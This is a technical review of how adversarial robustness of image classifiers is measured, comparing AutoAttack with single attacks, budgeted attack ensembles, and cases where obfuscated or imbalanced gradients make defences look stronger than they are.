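The margin-trained network scores 3.3 points higher than the other network under the untargeted margin attack, but 0.9 points lower under AutoAttack. Untargeted DLR, which has the same numerator as the margin, also ranks the two networks in the wrong order. APGD-CE ranks them correctly, even though it is the weaker attack on most leaderboard networks. MM+ closely matches AutoAttack on both networks, probably because its nine fixed targets give the network fewer ways to misdirect the search. PMA is untargeted and ends with a margin loss, so it might overstate the robustness of a margin-trained network, but its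 published tests don't show whether it does.

The probability margin also shares cross-entropy's weakness when a network is extremely confident. With logits of 500, 300, 100 and 0, for example, the computed loss is −1 and its gradient is zero, so PMA can't update the input. The first stage doesn't help, because the gradients of p_y and p_max are also zero. The logit margin still has a useful gradient, and an l-infinity attack that uses only the gradient's sign would take the same step however large the logits were. None of the 29 networks in PMA's main test appears to be this extreme, since robust accuracy under even PGD with cross-entropy was never more than 9.3 points above that under AutoAttack. PMA would probably fail in the same way as cross-entropy on Pang and colleagues' network from the 2020 evaluation, where cross-entropy overstated robustness by almost 90 points.

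SDM's losses also use probabilities, so they should have this problem too. MALT uses DLR and MM+ uses the logit margin. Both losses protect against large logits, but not against gradients that are zero or misleading for other reasons. None of the four attacks includes a gradient-free search like Square Attack, which made a large difference on Melis and colleagues' sparse ResNet. Xie and colleagues list PMA's reliance on gradients as one of its limitations.

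## Whether several attacks beat one at the same computing cost

An ensemble of attacks uses more computation than a single attack. On an image that none of its attacks break, AutoAttack makes nearly fifty times as many passes through the model as one run of APGD-CE. If the ensemble breaks more images, the reason may be that its attacks have different weaknesses, or only that it makes more attempts. Telling these apart requires giving both the same amount of computation, for example by restarting the single attack until it has used as many passes as the ensemble.

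An invented example shows that the answer can depend on how much computation is available. Suppose 100 images have an adversarial example within the limit. Each run of attack A has a 50% chance of breaking each of 80 images and never breaks the other 20. Each run of attack B has a 50% chance of breaking each of those 20 and never breaks the 80. Every run takes the same amount of computation, and the table gives the expected number of broken images.

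| Runs | All A | One run of B, the rest A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 75 | 80 |

With two runs, repeating A is better. A can break at most 80 images however often it runs, and by the fourth run it has already broken most of them, so a run of B adds more than another run of A.

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the blind spot of a good attack seems to be much smaller than 20%. On Croce and Hein's conventional CIFAR-10 networks, APGD-T alone came within a quarter of a percentage point of AutoAttack's robust accuracy. Adding different attacks therefore can't lower the measured accuracy of these networks much further, unless the new attacks succeed on inputs where all of AutoAttack's fail.

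### Robustness curves and the attack frontier

Scionis and colleagues have made the most thorough study of how to divide a fixed budget among attacks. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the network, as FAB does. For each image x, such an attack returns a distance d(x), which is zero if the network is wrong from the start. Robust accuracy at any limit ε is then the share of the n images with a larger distance:

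$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x) > \varepsilon\big]$$

One run therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every ε, whereas AutoAttack needs a new run for each ε.

Scionis and colleagues combine several attacks by keeping the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Combining every attack in their pool this way gives the attack frontier, the lowest curve that the pool can produce.

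Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, introduced a score for how close an attack comes to such a frontier, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

$$\mathrm{AOI} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{min} - A_{attack}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{min} - A_{frontier}}$$

Here ε_min is the smallest limit at which the frontier reaches zero, and each A is the area under a curve from 0 to ε_min. The product ρ(0)ε_min is the area under the curve of an attack that breaks nothing. The index is the area the attack removes divided by the area the frontier removes.

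Take four correctly classified images and two attacks, with distances in brightness levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area up to 6 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Attack B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4.25 | 87.5% |
| Frontier | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 100% |

The frontier reaches zero at 6, its largest distance. The area under each curve up to that point is the average distance, with anything above 6 counted as 6. For attack A, this average is (2 + 4 + 6 + 6)/4 = 4.5. An attack that broke nothing would leave an area of 6, so A removes 1.5 and the frontier removes 2.

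At ε = 4, both attacks and the frontier give a robust accuracy of 50%, although the attacks' indexes differ. At ε = 5, B matches the frontier at 25%, while A still gives 50%. The index therefore doesn't determine the gap at any particular ε, but it limits the average gap over the curve. If an attack has an index of 99%, its robust accuracy is on average at most one point above the frontier.

### Building ensembles within a budget

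The pool contains seven methods, and each norm uses only some of them. One is APGDmin, a new minimum-norm version of APGD that shrinks its perturbation limit after a success and widens it after a failure. Its loss is either cross-entropy or the difference-of-logits ratio. Each run can use up to 1,000 passes, and most methods can also start from five random points or aim at each of nine wrong classes. Running everything under l-infinity would take roughly 60,000 passes per image.

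A greedy algorithm selects the runs and the number of passes each gets. It starts with no runs. At each step, it compares every way of giving one run more passes and selects the one that raises the average index most per extra pass. If 400 passes of one attack would add four points and 1,000 passes of another would add six, it selects the first, which gains more per pass. It stops when the budget is used up or no addition would improve the index.

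Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They used 17 networks to choose the allocations and held out the other 13. For each norm, they built ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes, each extending the one before. The average index on the held-out networks stayed within 0.4 points of the average on the 17, so the allocations don't seem to be tailored to the networks used to choose them.

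Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was measured at ten values of ε and linearly interpolated between them. The table covers the 13 held-out networks, and its last two columns compare AutoAttack with the 12,000-pass ensemble.

| Norm | AutoAttack's average index | Ensemble, 4,000 passes | Ensemble, 12,000 passes | Index at least as high as AutoAttack's | Robust accuracy at the usual ε at least as low |
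|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.83 | 97.83 | 98.94 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| l2 | 97.14 | 98.83 | 99.56 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| l-infinity | 99.23 | 99.29 | 99.57 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The index favours the new ensembles, because the frontier comes from the same pool as they do and the allocation maximizes the index directly. The usual ε favours AutoAttack, which attacks at that limit. At that ε, the 12,000-pass ensembles lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack under l2 and 0.6 points more under l1, but 0.2 points less under l-infinity. Four of the five l-infinity networks in the last column are ties.

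The attacks' computing requirements are hard to compare because the number of passes AutoAttack uses varies by image, while the new ensembles use all their passes on every image. AutoAttack averaged between 192 and 6,691 passes per image on the held-out l-infinity networks, but an image that survives it has been through all 9,727. The 4,000-pass and 8,000-pass ensembles therefore use fewer passes than AutoAttack on the images that decide the result.

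Under l2, even the 4,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual ε on all 13 networks, probably because these particular attacks work better under l2. Extra computation can't explain the result, and variety probably can't either, since the new ensemble uses only gradient attacks and AutoAttack also includes Square Attack.

### How far AutoAttack falls short of the pool

AutoAttack's l2 shortfall occurs mainly on networks trained for a different norm. The next table shows, for all 30 networks, AutoAttack's robust accuracy at the usual l2 limit minus the 12,000-pass ensemble's, in percentage points.

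| Dataset | Norm used in training | Networks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 4 | −0.1 to 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 12 | 0 to 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | other, or several | 4 | 0 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity | 10 | 0.4 to 4.8 |

On the four networks trained for l2, AutoAttack's results match the ensemble's almost exactly. AutoAttack does worst on an ImageNet network by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, trained for l-infinity, where it estimates robustness at 20.3% and the ensemble at 15.5%. A single attack that matched AutoAttack on that network would overstate robustness by at least 4.8 points. The ImageNet row can't show whether the dataset or the training norm matters more, because none of its ten networks was trained for l2.

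Under l-infinity, AutoAttack's figure is at most 0.5 points above the ensemble's on each of the 30 networks, and on one it is 0.9 points below. Under l1, the differences range from −0.9 to 2.5 points. AutoAttack is therefore a good reference for l-infinity and for networks trained for l2, which is how RobustBench mostly uses it. It is a weaker reference for testing whether an l-infinity network's robustness carries over to l2 or l1.

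These comparisons only show errors that attacks in the pool can find. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, so the frontier itself may be far too high for a defence that obfuscates gradients.

### Rankings at other values of epsilon

Besides the changes under l2 on CIFAR-10, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the ranking under l-infinity as ε varied. Most of that movement probably happens at small ε, where a network's rank depends largely on its ordinary accuracy. Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of l-infinity curves cross at ε above the usual limit. The ranking at 4/255 may therefore be a better guide to the ranking at larger ε than the number of moves suggests.

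To rank defences without choosing an ε, they propose a Defense Optimality Index. It divides the area under a network's curve by the area for an imaginary network whose distance for each image is the largest that any real network in the set achieved. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, this ranking was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. The other two had a tie or small swaps at the lowest budget. A third of the computation was usually enough to rank the networks, even though the curves kept falling with more passes.

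They also suggest a way to reject a new defence early. More passes can only lower its curve, so if the curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the new defence will still be lower at 12,000 passes. A stronger attack could still lower the established defence's curve too.

### Where the passes went

The table shows how the 12,000-pass ensembles divided their budgets among attacks, which gives some indirect evidence on whether variety helps. It counts APGDmin's two losses as two methods.

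| Norm | Methods | First runs | Restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 4 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| l2 | 4 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| l-infinity | 4 | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

About three quarters of each budget went to repeating methods already in the ensemble, either from a new starting point or towards a chosen class. Under l-infinity, the two versions of APGDmin took 7,500 of the 12,000 passes. When the l-infinity budget rose from 4,000 to 12,000 passes, the algorithm added just one new method, and restarts took 6,900 of the 8,000 extra passes. Much of the gain from a larger budget therefore comes from repeating the same methods.

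But the algorithm never put all its passes into one method, although a single l-infinity method, with all its restarts and targets, could have used 15,000. Each time the algorithm began a new method, that method had a larger expected gain per pass than another start of one it had already chosen. These were small comparisons at equal compute, and they favored a new method at least three times for each norm.

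Scionis and colleagues don't report the gain from each choice, so the size of those wins is unknown. The gains are averages over 17 networks. A second method might have helped a lot on two networks and not at all on the other 15, in which case a single method would work as well for someone testing one ordinary network.

### Individual attacks in AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues tested attacks one at a time, with a limit of 2,000 passes per image. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and the more promising ones on four ImageNet networks. Attacks that need a fixed ε, such as APGD, split their passes among ten searches, each with a different ε.

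APGD still did very well under l-infinity. Its targeted version had the highest average index on both datasets, 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet, and its untargeted version reached 97.5% on CIFAR-10. The best attacks on CIFAR-10 reached about 93% under l1 and l2. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which Cinà and colleagues take as a sign that combining attacks could improve evaluations.

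That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't use equal compute. The CIFAR-10 frontier under l-infinity takes the best result from 33 implementations, each allowed 2,000 passes, for a total of up to 66,000. APGD-T's 2.4-point shortfall from that frontier could come from weaknesses that other attacks don't share, or from images it would have broken with more starts.

FAB's results are a clearer argument for using different attacks. Two implementations of FAB scored about 98% on one CIFAR-10 network but less than 1% on Xiao and colleagues' defence, which has discontinuous outputs. More starts would hardly have helped FAB on that defence, while APGD scored above 90% on it.

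The benchmark also shows that restarts can weaken an attack. APGD's l-infinity index on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.5% with the original code to 77.5% with the ART library's version, and under l1 it fell from 90.9% to about 26%. ART's version used five starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it had tried the smaller limits. The Probability Margin Attack had also become weaker when its steps were split among several starts. In Scionis and colleagues' ensembles, restarts came on top of first runs that mostly had 600 to 1,000 passes. More starts seem to help only when each gets a long enough run.

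On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1% under l-infinity, while another library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the two used different losses, though the original had been among the best on CIFAR-10 with the loss it used on ImageNet. Whatever the cause, versions of one attack can differ far more than the leading attacks differ from each other. A comparison of one attack with several could easily measure code quality rather than the effect of using more attacks.

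### AutoAE

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes AutoAE, an earlier method for building ensembles automatically. It uses much the same greedy rule at a single ε, repeatedly adding the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. Because an image can only be broken once, each addition helps less as the ensemble grows. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the ensemble's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible with the same number of steps. The guarantee applies to the network and images used to build the ensemble. It is loose, since AutoAE might break only 32% of the images when the best ensemble would break half.

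In practice it did much better. The pool contained 11 attacks, including both APGD losses and FAB. Each ensemble could use at most 1,000 steps, about half as many as AutoAttack's gradient attacks take on an image they fail to break. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for l-infinity and one for l2, each on a single older CIFAR-10 network, and tested them on 45 leading RobustBench defences. On every defence, the ensembles gave a robust accuracy equal to or lower than AutoAttack's.

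The difference from AutoAttack was below 0.2 points on 39 of the 45 networks and above one point on only two. It was 3.3 points on an l2 network by Rice and colleagues and 1.4 points on an ImageNet network by Wong and colleagues. A result from Scionis and colleagues gives the second difference some support, because their 12,000-pass ensemble also went below AutoAttack, by 0.5 points, on an ImageNet network by Wong and colleagues.

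Liu and colleagues built an attack ensemble specifically for the top CIFAR-10 network and report a robust accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under their general ensemble. The specialized ensemble drew on the same pool of attacks and used only 664 steps. This result is hard to believe because, on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy under Xie and colleagues' combination of 17 attacks was never more than 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. An error seems more likely than a real 20-point drop.

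AutoAE's results show that a well-chosen ensemble can match AutoAttack with far fewer steps. They don't show that the ensemble needed several kinds of attack, because each attack in the pool had only one starting point, and the algorithm could lengthen a run or add a different attack but couldn't rerun the same attack from a different starting point.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies separates the effect of using varied attacks from the effect of extra computation. AutoAE comes closest. It plots robust accuracy against the number of gradient evaluations for its l-infinity ensemble and several recent attacks. The ensemble gave the lowest robust accuracy and needed few gradient evaluations. But the chart covers only one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, apparently the one used to build the ensemble, and the other attacks were not built using that network.

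MALT and the Probability Margin Attack both closely match AutoAttack with a fraction of the computation. These results don't settle the question either, because an ensemble designed for the same small budget might still outperform both.

A direct test would give the best single method all 12,000 passes, with the most useful mix of restarts and targets, and compare it with the 12,000-pass ensemble on the same 13 networks. Scionis and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they could probably calculate it without running another attack, because they recorded the best distance from each run every ten passes.

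## Obfuscated gradients and the failure of single attacks

Gradient attacks rely on the gradient pointing towards inputs the network gets wrong. On some networks it doesn't, even though almost every input has an adversarial example close to it, so a gradient attack makes these networks look much more robust than they are. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term obfuscated gradients for masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable.

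Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed white-box robustness without certificates. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it, and the attacks didn't lower the published figures for either.

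### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative or because of numerical instability. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel usually gives the same row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

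Stochastic gradients come from randomized defences. The gradient from one run may not be accurate for the next, so attackers average gradients over many runs. Vanishing and exploding gradients typically come from defences that process the input repeatedly before classifying it. The gradient is then a product of many factors, and this product can shrink towards zero or grow without limit.

The table shows the accuracy that each of the seven defences, without added adversarial training, kept against Athalye and colleagues' attacks. They adapted the attack to every defence except LID. For LID, they attacked only the original classifier, and the detector still missed adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence.

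| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| LID, a detector of adversarial inputs | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
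| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |

Defense-GAN, which the attacks only partly defeated, replaces each image with a similar one produced by a generative network. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that a perfect version of this step would leave unchanged. The real version alters some of them, which seems to account for much of the defense's remaining accuracy.

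Their main tool against shattered gradients was BPDA, the technique that later lowered MeanSparse's figure on RobustBench by 2.5 points. Suppose a defence passes the picture through a step g, such as JPEG compression, and then through an ordinary classifier f. BPDA runs g as usual on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it treats g as if it had left the picture unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

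This works because g(x) is close to x. When it isn't, the attacker has to find a smooth function that resembles g. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit's sudden jump with a ramp. The replacement gradient is always slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. Using the smooth function on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless, because it was then attacking a different network.

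The thermometer encoding paper introduced its own attack for the defense, which left 50% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255. BPDA left 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, the paper's attack left 80% accuracy and BPDA left 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust, probably because the training examples were generated with the paper's weaker attack. A single attack can therefore overestimate the robustness of even an adversarially trained network if masked gradients also weakened the attack used in training.

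BPDA still counts as a single attack because it changes only how the search computes its gradient. But someone has to identify the step that interferes with the gradient and choose a replacement for it, and no fixed test such as APGD-T or AutoAttack does this.

### Masked gradients in the 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation included several networks with masked gradients. One used k-winners-take-all, an activation function that Xiao, Zhong and Zheng designed to destroy gradients (*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, 2019). The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for that network and five others.

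| Network | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
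| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Every attack overstates robustness by more than 13 points on at least one of these networks. The largest gap for APGD-T is 13.8 points, on k-winners-take-all. The largest gaps for the other three attacks range from 61 to 89 points.

### When cross-entropy rounds to zero

The networks by Pang and colleagues and by Atzmon and colleagues defeat APGD-CE through vanishing gradients, but the cause is the loss and not a long computation. A network with two classes shows how this happens. Write d for the correct logit minus the wrong one. Then

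$$\mathrm{CE} = \log(1+e^{-d}), \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}\,\nabla_x d$$

The vector ∇d gives the direction in which the pixels should change, and the fraction only scales it. The fraction is about 0.12 when d is 2 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when d is 20.

In exact arithmetic, even the smaller fraction would do no harm. An l-infinity attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign. An l2 attack scales the gradient to a fixed length, which cancels the fraction. Either attack stops only when the computer rounds the fraction to zero, which in single precision happens at a difference of around 90 or 100, depending on how the hardware treats very small numbers.

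Rounding can distort the gradient well before that. Software often computes the gradient in two parts, with a factor of p_y − 1 for the correct logit and p_j for the wrong one, where p_y and p_j are the corresponding probabilities. The largest single-precision number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so once d passes roughly 17, p_y rounds to 1 and the correct logit's part becomes zero. At d = 20, the attack still changes the input, but only in the direction that raises the wrong logit, regardless of the effect on the correct one.

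DLR has no such factor, because the scale of the logits cancels out. If the logits are 20, 0 and −20 and the first class is correct, the derivative of DLR with respect to the second logit is 1/40, while the derivative of cross-entropy is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Croce and Hein's results on Atzmon and colleagues' network fit this explanation closely. The cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value until they divided the logits by a constant. They ran six versions of PGD, as well as APGD, each with cross-entropy and five random starts, and all seven gave the same result, 78.94%. Step size can't matter if the attack never moves, so the small drop from 81.30% probably came from the random starting points alone.

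Pang and colleagues' network produces extreme logits by design. Each class's logit is the negative distance between the network's internal features for the picture and a fixed centre for that class. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. This gives each of the other classes a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is far too small to represent in single precision.

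Dividing the logits by a large constant helped Tramèr and colleagues only a little, lowering accuracy from 24% to 18%. In a similar experiment, Croce and Hein had reached 2.5% from a much higher starting accuracy. The gap may come from differences in the networks or code, and it shows how much a cross-entropy result can depend on numerical details when the logits are this extreme. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and minimized the squared distance to each wrong class's centre in turn, which lowered accuracy to less than 0.5%.

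### Imbalanced gradients

A gradient can also be large, stable and correct but still lead an attack the wrong way. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem for the logit margin z_max − z_y, which an attack can increase by raising the highest wrong logit or lowering the correct one. The gradients are imbalanced when one term's gradient dominates the other's and pushes the attack in a poor direction.

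Suppose an attacker can change a single number, up or down. Increasing it slightly lowers the correct logit by 3 and the wrong logit by 1, so the margin (wrong minus correct) rises by 2 and the attack keeps increasing the number. The correct logit then levels off while it is still above the wrong one, and the attack fails. Decreasing the number would have succeeded, because the wrong logit rises steeply a little further in that direction. An attack that followed only the wrong logit would have decreased the number and found the adversarial example.

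Ma and colleagues saw this on real networks. On four defences, 20-step PGD succeeded on more images when it maximized only the highest wrong logit than when it maximized the full margin. On a network with standard adversarial training, the full margin worked better, as expected. Their Margin Decomposition attack therefore starts by optimizing the margin's terms one at a time, then switches to the full margin. The Probability Margin Attack also uses this two-stage schedule.

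The next table shows robust accuracy for the four defences. "Targeted PGD" maximizes the logit margin towards each wrong class in turn, with small fixed steps. The Wang and Zhang network is a different version from the one in the earlier table.

| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | Margin Decomposition | Targeted PGD | APGD-T | Targeted Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
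| Zhang and Xu | 73.05 | 45.07 | 66.30 | 37.53 | 37.54 | 36.46 |
| Zhang and Wang | 69.35 | 42.16 | 43.37 | 37.29 | 36.72 | 36.65 |
| Wang and Zhang | 61.20 | 39.39 | 57.51 | 38.55 | 37.03 | 36.61 |
| Kim and Wang | 60.61 | 39.91 | 48.40 | 35.94 | 34.87 | 34.19 |

PGD with cross-entropy overstates robustness by 25 to 37 points. Untargeted Margin Decomposition removes most of that error, but its estimates are still 2.8 to 8.6 points too high. The targeted version overstates robustness by 0.1 to 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 to 1.9 for APGD-T.

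Trying every target isn't enough, though, since targeted PGD is still almost 30 points too high on Zhang and Xu's network. Step size is probably part of the reason. Targeted PGD changes each pixel value by 0.8 brightness levels per step, while APGD-T and Margin Decomposition start with steps of 16. Croce and Hein's results on the same network also suggest that step size matters, since PGD with untargeted DLR gave 59.16% with steps of 0.8 levels and 46.72% with steps of 16.

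The Probability Margin Attack gave nearly the same figures as untargeted Margin Decomposition on most ordinary leaderboard networks. If the two also give similar figures on these four defences, the Probability Margin Attack would overstate their robustness by several points too.

Ma and colleagues suspect label smoothing as a common cause. This is a widely used training technique that gives the network a softened answer to learn, with some probability spread evenly over the wrong classes. Three of the four defences use it. To test the idea, they trained the same type of network with and without it:

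| Training | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15 | 44.54 |

Label smoothing appears to add nearly six points to the adversarially trained network under PGD, but there is no gain under the stronger attack. Anyone who compared the two networks with PGD alone would conclude that label smoothing helps. Because label smoothing changes only the training labels, an evaluator couldn't spot the problem by looking at the architecture.

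More computation doesn't solve the problem. On 1,000 images, PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered the measured robust accuracy of Zhang and Xu's network only from 72.48% to 70.70%. All four defences also passed the five usual tests for obfuscated gradients.

On the defences Ma and colleagues tested, imbalanced gradients mainly distort the results of untargeted single attacks and affect AutoAttack much less. Their own ensemble, which replaces two of AutoAttack's attacks with Margin Decomposition attacks, gave a robust accuracy at most 0.40 points below AutoAttack's on any network.

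### k-winners-take-all

Most networks use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. k-winners-take-all keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Xiao and colleagues make k a fixed share of each layer's size.

With k = 2, a layer with outputs 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50 passes on only the two largest, 3.00 and 2.01. If a tiny change to the picture turns the outputs into 3.00, 2.00, 2.01 and 0.50, the layer passes on the third output instead of the second. The next layer gives these two neurons different weights, so its input jumps even though the picture hardly changed. That jump can change which neurons win in later layers.

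As a result, the network's output consists of small, disconnected pieces. Within each piece, the output changes smoothly and has a valid gradient, but that gradient contains no information about the next piece. Xiao and colleagues prove, for one layer with random weights, that the pieces become smaller as the layer gets wider. Training still works because the output jumps much less often when the weights change than when the image changes.

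To measure how small the pieces are, Tramèr and colleagues moved an image in a random direction. They found several sudden jumps in the logits within 0.1% of the brightness range, about one-thirtieth of the usual attack limit of 8/255. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

FAB-T does even worse, breaking none of the correctly classified images, because it estimates where the decision boundary lies by extending one small piece far beyond that piece's edge.

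Square Attack only compares the scores before and after each change, so it doesn't need to predict what lies across a jump. The jumps may even help it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that large swings in the logits could create adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be confident and correct, and a random search has thousands of chances to find one. Giving Square Attack more chances, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, lowered robust accuracy from 20.44% to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

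The black-box attack Xiao and colleagues had tested was weak. They made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network and tried them on the original. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best attacks of this type usually succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that neither group had tried an attack that queries the network directly. Croce and Hein's Square Attack result provided that missing test.

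A gradient attack can also succeed if it uses a better gradient. Xiao and colleagues argued that BPDA would fail because any smooth approximation would have to replace every layer, and the errors would build up. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which smooths out the individual pieces. After 100 steps of this attack, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with k-winners-take-all had 0.16% accuracy, compared with the published 50.0%. This was again much worse than adversarial training alone.

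That single attack uses the most common loss, and other attacks would add almost nothing to its result. It computes two million gradients per image, which takes four million forward and backward passes, about 400 times AutoAttack's maximum.

### When a new loss is enough

Croce and Hein ran APGD with three different losses, keeping the number of steps and the five random starts the same. The comparison separates failures caused by the loss from failures caused by the gradient itself.

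| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Untargeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 85.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.9 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| Wang and Zhang | 67.8 | 63.8 | 36.6 | 26.9 |
| Zhang and Xu | 69.4 | 64.4 | 49.4 | 36.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 32.4 | 32.1 | 31.3 | 18.5 |

Replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin completely fixes the attack on the first two networks. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, the single attack even gives slightly lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack. Both networks have useful gradients, but cross-entropy multiplies them by a number that rounds to zero.

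For the two networks in the middle, switching to the DLR loss helps considerably, but the results come close to AutoAttack's only when the attack also targets each wrong class in turn, as APGD-T does. Even then, they differ by one to three points.

The three losses give almost the same result on k-winners-take-all, and all overstate robustness by about 13 points. Each loss uses the gradients of the logits, which are uninformative beyond a tiny distance. Only a gradient-free attack or one that uses a replacement gradient can do much better.

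Sometimes the attacker can simply leave out the steps that shatter the gradient. One defence in Tramèr and colleagues' study combined several classifiers using error-correcting codes and had a claimed accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10. Its code applied a sigmoid function, which squeezes values into the range from 0 to 1, and then took logarithms, which made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing both operations and switching to a margin loss lowered accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class with five restarts brought it under 5%.

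### Square Attack on its own

Although Square Attack ignores gradients, the 2020 results are strong evidence against relying on it alone for networks like these. Among the six networks in the first of Croce and Hein's tables above, it comes close to AutoAttack only on k-winners-take-all, where AutoAttack's own figure was far too high. On Pang and colleagues' network, Square Attack leaves 35.82% accuracy when the true figure is zero.

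Square Attack fails more seriously on Chan and colleagues' network, which is trained so that its gradients look like natural images. APGD-CE reduces the network's accuracy to 2.06%, but Square Attack reduces it only to 71.43%. On a 2019 ensemble of networks by Pang and colleagues, tested at a smaller perturbation limit of 0.02, accuracy is 88.55% under Square Attack and 0% under AutoAttack.

Random search is inefficient when an image has thousands of values to change, so a high robust accuracy under Square Attack may mean only that 5,000 queries weren't enough. A low robust accuracy is more useful, because if Square Attack breaks images that a gradient attack missed, as it did on k-winners-take-all, the gradient attack's figure is too high.

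### Spiking and quantized networks

Architectures can mask gradients even when they weren't intended as a defence. In a spiking neural network, each neuron accumulates input until it crosses a threshold, then sends a spike. This response is all-or-nothing, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold. To train such networks, researchers replace the derivative on the backward pass with a smooth curve called a surrogate gradient, much like BPDA.

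An attacker needs a surrogate too, and the one that works best for training may not work well for attacking. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that the common practice of reusing the training surrogate can give a false sense of security. Its evaluation instead tries several surrogates on each input and counts the input as broken if any of them succeeds. It does this for PGD and for APGD with each of its two losses, and runs Square Attack separately.

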